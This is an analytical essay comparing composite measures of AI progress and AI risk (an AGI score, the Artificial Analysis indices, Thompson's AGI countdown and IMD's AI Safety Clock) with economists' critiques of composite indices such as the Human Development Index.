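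The cap is essential because, with equal weights and no cap, the FrontierMath result alone would bring the average of the six ratios to 159%, even if AI had scored zero on the other five tests. With the cap, the average reaches 100% only when AI has matched the experts on every test. AI had done so by June 2026, so the site reported that AI had reached its threshold for AGI.

The site's arithmetic is sound, but its definition of AGI is narrow. None of its six benchmarks tests whether a system can understand speech or remember a conversation from last week, and the domains that include these abilities make up 20% of the AGI score. The site also uses the best AI score on each benchmark, so its average may combine results from different models. Its 100% doesn't contradict GPT-5's 57% on the AGI score, because the two figures measure different things.

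### Workarounds

Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability, because a model can often complete a task without it. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". For example, developers make up for the lack of long-term memory by loading everything a model might need into a huge context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. They make up for unreliable recall by connecting the model to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues think both workarounds create an illusion of generality and lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

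One could object that people use notebooks and search engines too, and that an employer cares only whether the work gets done. "A Definition of AGI" argues that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience, and that retrieving facts from a database doesn't amount to learning from what has happened. The paper allows for an artificial solution that does learn this way, such as an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience. Its argument has force for long jobs. For an afternoon's work, a workaround may be as good as learning from experience, and a buyer would want a measure that gives credit for it.

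### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an average of this more practical kind. Its Intelligence Index combines benchmarks of useful work, most of which let the model use tools such as a command line. The company does not define AGI, and no point on the scale represents a human. A score of 100 would mean full marks on every test. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, from November 2026, which combines nine tests.

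| Category (25% each) | Test | What the model does | Tasks | Runs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Works on business projects with thousands of files | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across several business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of real open-source projects | 132 | 3 | 15% |
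| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks on a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research workflows on a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions, or admits that it doesn't know | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard exam questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

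The total is a weighted average of the category scores. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who keeps an online gallery of models, lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Their simple mean is 26.05, close to the official total of 26.0. The total doesn't show that the model scored about three times as high on knowledge work as on science, though scores on such different tests may not be comparable.

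AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result is an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, which comes largely from comparing models' work in pairs. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating in October 2026, 1,812, which converts to (1,812 − 500) ÷ 2,000, or 65.6%. Because this formula is fixed, a new record doesn't change other models' scores. The company also freezes each model's rating on the day it adds the model, since the rating would otherwise drift as new models were added.

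Some of the tests are stricter than a plain average. A model that breaks a safety rule in an AutomationBench task gets zero for the task, however much of the work it completed. A FrontierCode change gets zero if it fails any check that would stop a project's maintainer from accepting it. In the overall score, though, a high score on one of the nine tests can make up for a low score on another. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led overall with 58 points but came first on only three tests. Five other models led the remaining six.

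A model's score also depends on how much computing it is allowed to use. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point gap was larger than the 12 points separating Opus from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model.

The published task counts allow a rough estimate of the error. If the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science are a random sample of scientific work, a score of about 60% has a margin of more than 11 points either way. By the same reasoning, the margin for the whole index is about three points. Repeating each task three or five times evens out a model's lucky and unlucky attempts, but not the error from the choice of tasks. Some of the error cancels out when two models take the same tests, but Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra was still too small to show which was better.

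Grading also adds some error, because AI models do much of it. Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge the comparisons in AA-Briefcase, to limit bias towards any one family of models. In August 2026 it replaced the models that graded three of its tests. Most scores moved by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points even though the model itself had not changed.

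### When the tests change

New tests have moved the scores much further. For version 4, in January 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped three older benchmarks, including two of the six that AGI.CLOCK was still using in June. The top score fell from 73 to 50, according to the technology news site The Decoder. By October, when version 5 came out, the company had removed or revised every test in version 4.

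Version 5 changed the gaps between models as well as the level of their scores. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5. The difference between the lowest and highest effort settings of GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 10 points to 20. The company had a good reason to change the tests, since harder tests separate the best models more clearly. It had removed 30 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2 because seven leading models solved them on every attempt. But somebody who compared scores from before and after October would wrongly conclude that open-weight models had suddenly fallen much further behind.

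Statisticians who maintain consumer price indices have the same problem whenever they update the basket of goods. They price the old and new baskets in the same month and use the overlap to link the two series. Artificial Analysis could link versions of its index in a similar way, but no single conversion factor would turn a 3-point gap into a 12-point gap and keep the other gaps correct. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard on AI progress, dropped the Intelligence Index in November 2026 because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models, and switched to the ECI.

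Artificial Analysis has stopped relying on the average for long-term trends. Alongside version 5, it launched a Progress Index, which it describes as a scale that stays consistent over time. The Progress Index uses item response theory, as the ECI does, so it is a latent-trait index made from the company's own test results. On the company's *AI Trends* page, the charts of capability over time use the Progress Index, while the rankings of current models still use the Intelligence Index. This division is sensible because a weighted average of today's hardest tests helps a buyer choose between today's models but can't give a rate of change once the tests have changed.

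Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index for this reason. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. Raschka converted the difference into time by finding the first closed model to reach 337. It was Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days earlier, so the open-weight lag was about three months. This lag depends only on the order of the scores and the release dates, so stretching or squeezing the scale would change the 31-point gap but not the lag. Errors in the scores could still change the lag, because a difference of a few points could pick out a different model with a different release date.

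### Who decides the weights

Because every domain counts for 10%, the result depends on how the theory divides up the mind. Memory has three of the ten domains, so it gets 30% of the marks, three times as much as mathematics. Older versions of CHC theory treated long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If the authors had followed them, memory would have counted for less and GPT-5 would have scored higher. Within the domains, the authors chose unequal weights by judgement. Recognising speech and avoiding hallucinations (made-up facts) are worth 4% each, while planning and reacting quickly to a signal are worth 1% each.

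Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, but say that these are one of many possible configurations and that others could be reasonable. They also advise reporting the whole profile, which partly answers the objection because readers can then apply their own weights.

A stronger reply would have been that, under any set of weights, a model gets 100% only if it earns full marks for everything. The weights therefore don't affect what counts as AGI or the finding that GPT-5 fell short. They affect only scores between 0% and 100%, so the claim that GPT-5 is not an AGI by this definition is much safer than the claim that it is 57% of the way there.

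The Intelligence Index has no such fixed goal, so its weights are more open to criticism. In January 2026 its four categories counted equally. In June the company raised the share of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, to 34% and cut general knowledge and skills to 18%. In October it returned to four equal weights. Each choice is defensible, but the data provide no basis for preferring one over another.

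A clear purpose can settle how to weight an index's components. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for professions such as law and medicine, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in the field's real tasks. The finance index gives 30% to multi-step knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. An accountant can dispute these figures with evidence of what accountants do at work. No similar evidence exists for how much weight hearing should have in a measure of general intelligence.

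### Human abilities in machines

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another, and machines may not be organised in the same way. GPT-4 scored eight out of ten for general knowledge and zero for storing new memories. No person could have this combination, because people acquire knowledge by storing memories, whereas GPT-4 acquired its knowledge during training and then stopped learning. A good vocabulary score is strong evidence of a person's other abilities, but it may be only weak evidence of a machine's.

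The paper replies that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any definition has to start with them. It also tests the narrow abilities one by one, so the score doesn't require a machine's abilities to rise and fall together as a person's do. This reply succeeds if the goal is to match a human, because human abilities are then the right checklist, even for a machine that works quite differently inside.

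It deals less well with another problem, which is that factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. If nearly all adults do something equally well, their scores vary too little to correlate with other scores, so no factor appears. The theory could therefore omit an ability that nearly everyone has but a machine may lack. The authors include some tests of such abilities, such as asking what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, but they acknowledge that their list isn't exhaustive.

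Even when a basic ability is on the list, it may count for very little. Artificial Analysis ran an earlier version of Terminal-Bench with a limit on the number of steps per task, and found that the limit mostly cut off models that kept repeating an approach that wasn't working. Most adults would notice after a few attempts and try something else or ask for help. The card-sorting test measures a similar ability, because the test-taker has to drop a rule once it stops working, but adaptation counts for only 1% of the score.

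## The case for informed judgement: Thompson's countdown and the AI Safety Clock

Nearly every adult can also make a cup of coffee in someone else's kitchen. None of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index measures this, and the AGI score excludes physical skills. Robot makers do publish success rates, but they choose their own tasks. In 2026 T-Rex, a system for controlling robot hands, succeeded 65% of the time on average across 12 tasks. Generalist AI reported 59% for its model GEN-1.5 across ten different tasks, after a single demonstration of each. Nobody can tell from these figures which system is better. Regulation is even harder to measure, because a law has no percentage score and may have little effect until somebody enforces it.

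Someone who follows the field closely can weigh such evidence anyway, as examiners do when they mark essays. They can give less credit to a staged demonstration, or count a new ability before a benchmark exists for it. If they put their name to the figure and explain every change, other people can check their reasoning. Alan Thompson does this alone for progress toward AGI, and a team at IMD does something similar for the danger from AI.

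### Thompson's definition and his log

The median human in Thompson's definition of AGI is a 30-year-old woman from India who speaks two languages, has an IQ of about 100, can assemble IKEA furniture and can't build a house. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* includes a checklist of 15 abilities based on this description, among them detecting smells and telling the truth without making things up. The definition is not fully settled, because Thompson also describes AGI as matching or beating "any human, in practically every field", a far higher standard than the median.

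One reader objected to the requirement that an AGI have a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking lost the use of his without becoming any less intelligent. Thompson replied that Hawking had already had more than two decades of ordinary physical experience, that intelligence includes dealing with new situations, including physical ones, and that IQ tests for children involve handling blocks and toys. The point about Hawking's early life concerns how people become intelligent, and a machine might do so differently. The point about new situations is reasonable if the goal is a machine that can do what people do.

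Thompson's log credits early research on neural networks and computing with the first 10%. It reaches 20% with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. These are some of the later readings:

| Date | Reading | What Thompson logged |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 30% | GPT-3 |
| May 2022 | 39% | Gato, a DeepMind model that could chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm |
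| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | 61% | Google's Gemini Ultra |
| September 2024 | 81% | OpenAI's o1 |
| December 2024 | 88% | OpenAI's o3 |
| April 2025, unchanged in July | 94% | The robot NEO, from the company 1X, working by itself in a home |
| January 2026 | 97% | A plan by Google and Boston Dynamics to put Google's AI in Atlas robots |
| July 2026 | 98% | Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 |
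| September 2026 | 99% | The robot model Helix 2.5 |

Thompson states no rule for how much each advance adds to the percentage. Gato added eight points and GPT-4 added six. The percentage also isn't the share of the checklist that AI has completed. In July 2026 Thompson had it at 98%, although at least three of the 15 items were still open: truthfulness, coffee and IKEA furniture. If the items had equal weight, the percentage could have been no higher than 80%.

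### Why some news counts

Thompson explains some of his decisions well. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Thompson noted that screwing, precise insertion and reaching to floors and shelves are the main movements in assembling furniture. He added a point for the new system but left the IKEA test open, because 36% is below the reliability of a median human. Readers can check the measured result, the human standard and the conclusion separately.

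In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and Thompson didn't change his countdown. He was waiting for progress in dexterity, the physical senses and "adaptive learning", a model's ability to keep learning after training. He also gave no credit that month when Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% on SimpleBench, a test full of trick questions on which nine ordinary people had averaged 83.7%. Both decisions fit his definition, since neither result showed a machine catching up with people at physical work.

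Thompson has not always treated similar news alike. He raised the reading from 75% to 76% when AI reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, but left it at 94% when AI reached the gold-medal standard a year later. Neither result should have counted by the standard of a median human, who would not win a medal.

The robotics entries have the same problem. In April 2026 Thompson wrote that a model called π0.7 could install a screw, which he described as a large part of the IKEA test, but he kept the reading at 97%. Three months later he cited the same skill when he raised it to 98%. The model in that entry, Gemini Robotics 2, could also control a whole humanoid body, which may explain the difference. The rise from 96% to 97% in January is harder to defend, because it came with an announcement that Google and Boston Dynamics aimed to combine their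 technologies, which was a plan rather than a demonstrated ability.

### The coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should count as AGI if it could walk into a strange house, find what it needed and make a cup of coffee. Thompson placed this test at around 80% on his scale. In September 2024 he reported that the robot NEO had walked into a strange house and made filter coffee from scratch, though he put a question mark beside the part about finding the tools. That month he raised the reading from 76% to 81% because of o1, a model with no body, and gave no points for NEO's coffee-making.

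Two years later, Thompson credited Helix 2.5 with fulfilling the coffee test and moved the countdown to 99%. The tasks he lists for Helix 2.5 involve tidying, towels and beds. A robot that can handle those may well be able to make coffee, but the test requires it to do so. He may have been right to doubt the 2024 demonstration, but then the reading should have stayed below 80% until a robot passed.

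Thompson didn't hold the countdown to his other markers either. He placed truthfulness at around 50%, a level the countdown reached in June 2023, but he didn't tick it off until October 2026. In March 2023 he wrote that the countdown required a physical body to get to 60%. That December he moved it to 61% in response to Gemini Ultra, which has no body, although he had by then logged several experiments with language models in robots. In February 2025 he predicted that the countdown would reach 100% as soon as models that handle both images and text were embodied in humanoid robots. When Gemini Robotics 2 controlled entire humanoids in July 2026, he moved it to 98%. Not declaring AGI was sensible, since the robot usually failed to screw in a light bulb, but it meant dropping a rule he had announced in advance.

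### Four dates for 100%

In 2023, readers of the countdown used its past values to project when it would reach 100%. Two of the projections came from giving GPT-4 the milestones, and one from polynomial regression, which fits a curve to the dates and percentages.

| Projection made | Method | Date given for 100% | Thompson's reading at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | 26 January 2025 | 88% |
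| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| October 2023 | A reader's chart | July 2026 | 98% |
| July 2023 | Polynomial regression | October 2026 | 99% |

All four dates passed without the countdown reaching 100%. The later projections missed by fewer percentage points, but this is weak evidence that they were better, because a rising countdown will be closer to 100% at later dates.

The countdown gained 40 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o3, but only 11 in the next 21. Epoch AI found that AI models improved faster than before during much of that second period. Thompson may have added points more slowly because robots were improving more slowly than language models, or because the remaining abilities are harder. He may also have become more reluctant to add points as fewer remained. Readers can't use the log to separate these explanations, because he never fixed what each point was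 worth. For the same reason, a reading of 99% doesn't mean that 1% of the work is left. In September 2026, with the reading at 98%, he still listed physical skills, adaptive learning and the senses as unfinished, so the last two points had to cover all of them.

Thompson defended the countdown in October 2025, when it stood at 95%, in a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. He called his milestones consistent and justified, and objected that the AGI score leaves out the body and compares machines with experts instead of the median human. He also criticised its basis in CHC theory, quoting Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, who regards general intelligence as a statistical artefact. McGrew's view does little to weaken the AGI score, because adding up ten separate abilities doesn't require a general factor.

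Thompson also accused the paper of bias because its authors include a long-time critic of AI. Bias is a greater worry for a gauge with a single judge, particularly one whose business is advising people about AI. But Thompson has published his reasons for years, and nobody could have found the inconsistencies without them.

### The AI Safety Clock

IMD (2024) launched its clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight, borrowing the image from the Doomsday Clock. Its descriptions of midnight have varied. The launch statement referred to significant harm from "uncontrolled AGI", while Michael Wade, the professor who created the clock, wrote in TIME of a tipping point that could bring about existential risks, which are much worse than significant harm. A year later, IMD (2025) described midnight as the moment when AGI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests.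 Experts who agree on all the facts could therefore set the clock to different times because they define midnight differently.

The team considers three dimensions. Sophistication is how well AI reasons and solves problems, autonomy is how far it works without people, and execution is its ability to affect the world through robots, infrastructure, social networks or weapons. The team also takes account of laws and companies' own safety policies. For evidence it draws on its dashboard of websites and news feeds, its own research and expert opinion. It has published five settings:

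| Date | Minutes to midnight | Some of the reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid progress in language models, first signs of AI agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | Better agents, closer ties between AI companies and the military |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap open models, deregulation in the United States |
| September 2025 | 20 | Companies using agents on a large scale, AI weapons, humanoid robots |
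| March 2026 | 18 | Agents in mainstream products, AI in infrastructure and the military |

The clock runs from 11 pm to midnight, so the three-minute move in December covered a twentieth of the scale. IMD (2024) called it "a major bump", and Wade described the original 29 minutes as "about halfway there". By the same arithmetic, 18 minutes would be 70% of the way. But IMD has not explained what state of the world 11 pm represents, so these fractions have no clear meaning.

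IMD also hasn't published weights for the three dimensions. Weights and formulas matter here because IMD argues that even a highly sophisticated and autonomous AI poses limited risk if it can't carry out its plans. Suppose an AI scored 90 for sophistication, 90 for autonomy and 10 for execution. A plain average would give 63, while a geometric mean would give 43. A formula that limits how far high scores can offset a low one would fit IMD's argument better, but readers can't tell whether the team uses one, or any formula at all.

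The clock also has no rule for moving its hand. Wade wrote in IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024) that the clock moves away from midnight whenever governments put meaningful guardrails in place. He gave the European Union's AI Act as an example, and said that the veto of a Californian safety bill had moved the clock forward. Yet every published change has been toward midnight. Regulation may have reduced some of those moves. In March 2026 IMD noted that the EU had begun to enforce its law and that the United States was pursuing military AI aggressively. The clock moved forward two minutes, but technology and American policy may have moved it forward four while European enforcement moved it back two. A regulator could not tell from the total whether the law had helped.

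IMD defends its use of judgement by arguing that combining assessments from people with different expertise improves accuracy, especially when they work independently. This is a good argument, because independent errors partly cancel out, but it applies only if the experts form their views before hearing one another's. IMD has not published how many experts contribute, whether they choose separate figures first, or how closely those figures agree.

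IMD calls the clock's method a first version, acknowledges that there are few if any true experts on AGI risk, and offers the clock as a signal of trends, not a prediction of when uncontrolled AGI will arrive. Wade was less cautious in TIME, where he wrote that the warning was "based on hard data". Counts of websites and news feeds show how much the team monitors, but they don't determine whether a new law or a new robot should move the clock by one minute or three.

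Soon after the clock's launch, Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* objected that it had no scientific body behind it and that Wade's post depended on money from TONOMUS, a subsidiary of the Saudi development project NEOM. The funding is worth knowing about, but it doesn't show that 29 minutes to midnight was the wrong setting. The article's dismissal of language models as "word calculators" is less convincing now, but its complaint that the clock is inscrutable still holds.

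### Making judgement testable

Both gauges would be easier to trust if their makers fixed some rules in advance. Thompson could announce that the coffee test requires a robot to succeed in nine out of ten kitchens it has never seen, and that passing is worth five points. Then anyone could work out how much a new demonstration should change the reading. He would still need judgement to choose the tests and the points, but he would have to make those choices before knowing which company had passed.

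He could also give other specialists his log with the percentages removed and ask each of them to supply a figure. IMD could do the same with its experts. Suppose five of them privately set the clock at 10, 15, 18, 22 and 25 minutes to midnight. The average is 18, with a 95% interval of about seven minutes either way. Suppose that six months later they move their settings forward by 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 minutes. The average move is two minutes, with an interval of less than one minute either way. The experts would disagree widely about how close midnight is but agree that it had become closer. If IMD published individual settings, readcould check whether its experts also agree more about the clock's movement than about its position.

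Experts can agree and still be wrong, though, because those who read the same news may all make the same mistake. To measure accuracy, the makers need predictions that can be checked before the clock reaches midnight or the countdown reaches 100%. In March 2026 IMD wrote that the clock's next move would probably depend on whether AI crossed "certain thresholds", such as agents operating continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight, but it attached no numbers. It could ask each expert for the probability that, by a stated date, a company will run agents across at least three organisations for a month without anyone approving their actions.

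Forecasters commonly grade such answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An expert who said 70% would score 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so experts who averaged well below that over several dozen questions would have shown that they predict better than chance. IMD could print their average next to the time on the clock.

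## The case against a single number

Announcing the rules in advance would make a gauge easier to check, but some critics object to publishing any single figure. Economists developed this argument in disputes about how to rank countries. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Martin Ravallion (2011), who directed research on development at the World Bank, used "mashup index" for a composite whose builder is limited only by the available data in choosing components and weights. He excluded gross domestic product, because prices provide its weights, but included the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calculates from life expectancy, schooling and income. Economists have no accepted theory of how many years of schooling are worth a year of life.

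The Human Development Index implicitly sets an exchange rate between health, education and income. If life expectancy falls, its formula determines how much income must rise to keep the total unchanged. Builders of such indices usually publish the weights they give to normalised scores, such as a third for each of these three components. They rarely convert those weights into years of life and dollars, which would show readers the trade-offs they are accepting and might lead them to object.

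### Fifty-two cents for a year of life

In 2010 the UNDP switched the Human Development Index from a plain average of its components to a geometric mean, so a high score on one component makes up less for a low score on another. Ravallion (2011) worked out what the new formula implied for Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*.

Zimbabwe had a life expectancy of 47 years and an average income of about $176 a year. The formula counts life expectancy from a floor of 20 years, which left Zimbabwe with 27. Losing one year would cut its health score to 26/27 of the old value. Because the formula multiplies the three scores, the income score would have to rise by a factor of 27/26, or 3.8%, to compensate. The income score is proportional to ln(income ÷ $163), where $163 is the income floor. For Zimbabwe this was ln(176 ÷ 163) = 0.0767.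 Raising it by 3.8% gives 0.0797, which corresponds to an income of $176.52.

An extra 52 cents per person would therefore have made up for the loss of a year of life. Ravallion calculated that a year was priced at $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest price was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest.

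The geometric mean was largely responsible. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the floor that its income score was almost zero, and a few extra cents could raise that score by a large percentage. As a result, a very small gain in income could make up for the loss of a year of life, even though the UNDP had chosen the formula to limit such compensation. Ravallion suspects that nobody had checked the formula for this effect.

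Francisco Rodríguez, who worked on the index at the UNDP, replied that these trade-offs were irrelevant and that it was "incorrect" to calculate them. He and two colleagues argued that the HDI isn't a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-offs don't express anyone's values. But the trade-offs matter even if no government tries to maximise the index, because they determine whether a country's "human development" has gone up or down. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, also pointed out that Rodríguez had criticised the old formula for its constant trade-offs, which would make little sense if trade-offs didn't matter.

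*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* argues that Ravallion's preferred alternative to the HDI has more sensible trade-offs but produces less sensible rankings. By Ravallion's own figures, switching to it would lift Qatar from 38th place to third and drop New Zealand from third to 18th. Checking an index's trade-offs is necessary, but fixing them may create a different problem.

AI indices also have exchange rates between their tests. In the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the 40 physics problems in CritPt count for as much as the 1,000 exam questions in HLE-Diamond, so solving one more physics problem raises the total as much as answering 25 more exam questions. Artificial Analysis chose the weights, but the 25-to-one rate also depends on how many questions each test happens to contain. The rate may be reasonable, given how hard the physics is, but nobody has argued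 for it.

Ravallion also discusses a statistical method of setting weights, similar to the ECI's, that economists used for indices of how well countries are governed. He accepts it only if all the components reflect the same hidden quantity, a condition that statisticians can test.

### Dashboards

Critics of composites usually recommend a dashboard, which shows several indicators side by side without a total. The Stiglitz Commission's *Measurement of Economic Performance and Social Progress*, which came out of a 2008 request by the French president, gives the example of a car with a meter that adds the speed to the amount of petrol left. The driver needs both numbers, but their sum is useless. IMD's AI Safety Clock has a similar fault because its single reading combines advances in technology with changes in regulation.

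Ravallion gives an example of a decision that needs the separate numbers. A government can offer each district either cash or better public services. Some districts have low incomes but good services, and others have the reverse. An index of overall poverty would identify the worst-off districts, but officials who relied on it would give better services to some districts that needed cash.

The commission left room for some totals, asking statistical offices to supply the data people need to build different indices of the quality of life. France's statistics office, INSEE, observes that many dashboards contain too many indicators, of too many kinds, and says the commission wanted dashboards to be short and coherent.

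In a passage that the United Nations has reproduced, the economist Andrew Sharpe divides researchers into non-aggregators and aggregators, who believe that a single summary number attracts journalists and, through them, policymakers. The UN's own experience suggests that the demand for such a number is hard to avoid. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators. The group acknowledges that when some indicators improve and others get worse, the dashboard doesn't show whether a country is better off overall. Its members also wanted a headline index but couldn't agree on one. In September, after more than 160 submissions, the United Nations (2026) reported that some contributors wanted no headline number, some a few and others a single index.

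Another argument for totals is that people will add up the indicators in their heads anyway. Someone in an engineering office choosing between two models must decide how much coding matters compared with maths, and colleagues can't examine those private weights. With a published index, everyone can see the weights and dispute them.

This is a good argument for stating weights openly, though publishing them can discourage debate as easily as start it. Ravallion notes that in the HDI's first 20 years, the UNDP never changed the equal weights on its three components. An index can also lead governments to work on their ranking instead of on development. A cabinet minister told Ravallion that his president had ordered him to improve the country's position in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. The minister picked the key indicators, changed a few laws and raised the ranking considerably,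 but admitted that the changes would probably do little for the country's development.

Ravallion would keep mashup indices but wants clearer warnings, and he praises an OECD website that lets visitors set their own weights and see how the countries rank. Someone choosing an AI model could do the same with the separate scores that Artificial Analysis publishes. This would suit them better than a total with fixed weights or an unweighted list of scores, but it wouldn't give the public one number to follow.

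### Steps of unknown size

Even if everyone agreed on the components and weights, equal steps on an index might not represent equal gains in ability. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no one can show that the steps on any existing measure of AI are equal.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, and the first two runners could be a second or a minute apart. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. Anyone who says that progress has sped up is comparing differences, which requires an interval scale.

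Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the models score 50%, 75% and 90% on the same test. Whether progress is speeding up depends on the scale used to measure it.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | First gain | Second gain | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a correct answer (right ÷ wrong) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 | Speeds up |
| Percentage correct | 50 | 75 | 90 | 25 | 15 | Slows down |
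| Number of times the odds have tripled | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Stays steady |

The three scales contain the same information and put the models in the same order. If the scores measure only the order of the models' abilities, all three scales are legitimate, and switching from odds to percentages turns an acceleration into a slowdown. Someone who prefers one scale needs a reason from outside the test.

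Percentages are not an obvious way to measure progress toward AGI. Lewis points out that an autopilot that is right 99% of the time may be as useless as one that is right 90% of the time, so nearly all the value is in the last fraction of a percent. But for scientific breakthroughs, the first 1% of successes might matter most.

Elo ratings are based on the odds of winning. They work well in chess, where being good mostly means beating other players, but most work isn't a contest. If one model beats another in 99.9% of coding competitions, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to one, but it isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at coding. It may win nearly every time by making only slightly fewer mistakes.

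The spacing between ECI scores depends on the index's S-shaped curve, and Lewis notes that its developers also tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%. The two versions fitted the data almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868, so the fit gives little reason to prefer one spacing to the other. Lewis concedes that this choice mainly affects the details. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so charts of either look much the same.

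Lewis's larger concern is the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the ECI can only rank models, not measure the gaps between them. Researchers also design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 along with many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and Lewis suggests that the ECI's acceleration that year could partly reflect tests that suited the new models. He calls the evidence "far from conclusive", because the same pattern would appear if progress really had sped up.

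Some comparisons between gaps hold under any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order. On the ECI, o3 lies between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is always larger than the gap from o3 to GPT-5. A claim of acceleration depends more on the choice of scale, because it compares one period with the next and neither gap contains the other. The ECI's growth rate rose from 6 points a year to 14. A critic who denies that this shows acceleration would have to argue that a point low on the scale represents more than twice as much ability as a point high on it. That is possible, but Lewis's evidence isn't strong enough to establish it.

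Defenders of measurement can instead use a scale whose units already have a meaning. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long people take to do various tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. An hour of work is the same length anywhere on this scale, and the scale has a true zero.

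Lewis replies that equal steps in time may not be equal steps in capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. At an 80% success rate, the update would still be about 40% as large as all earlier progress combined. Lewis thinks the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, so each doubling of the horizon might be an equal step in capability, and progress that looks explosive in minutes would be fairly steady.

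His objection defeats the claim that Opus 4.6 was more than twice as capable as Opus 4.5. It doesn't affect the claim that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks more than twice as long, which is what a manager deciding how much work to delegate would want to know. Index points could also be interpreted in terms of task length if the two kept a steady relationship, but then people should state the rate of progress in hours.

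Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad. The price people will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, though not how much capability they are buying. He also accepts that a proper scale may come one day. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different readings because the liquids expand differently. Physicists settled on a true scale of temperature only by improving their theories and instruments together, and nobody yet has a comparable theory of AI capability.

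### Ten numbers instead of one

In 2021 Deborah Raji and four co-authors criticised AI researchers for treating benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as tests of general ability. They argued that any benchmark is a limited set of tasks made for a particular purpose. Combining many benchmarks answers part of this criticism, but the combined score doesn't show which tasks a model can do.

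In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), a framework that assesses ten abilities separately: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Researchers would first test an AI system on many tasks for each ability, all kept out of its training data. They would then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults and find where the system falls in the range of human scores for each ability.

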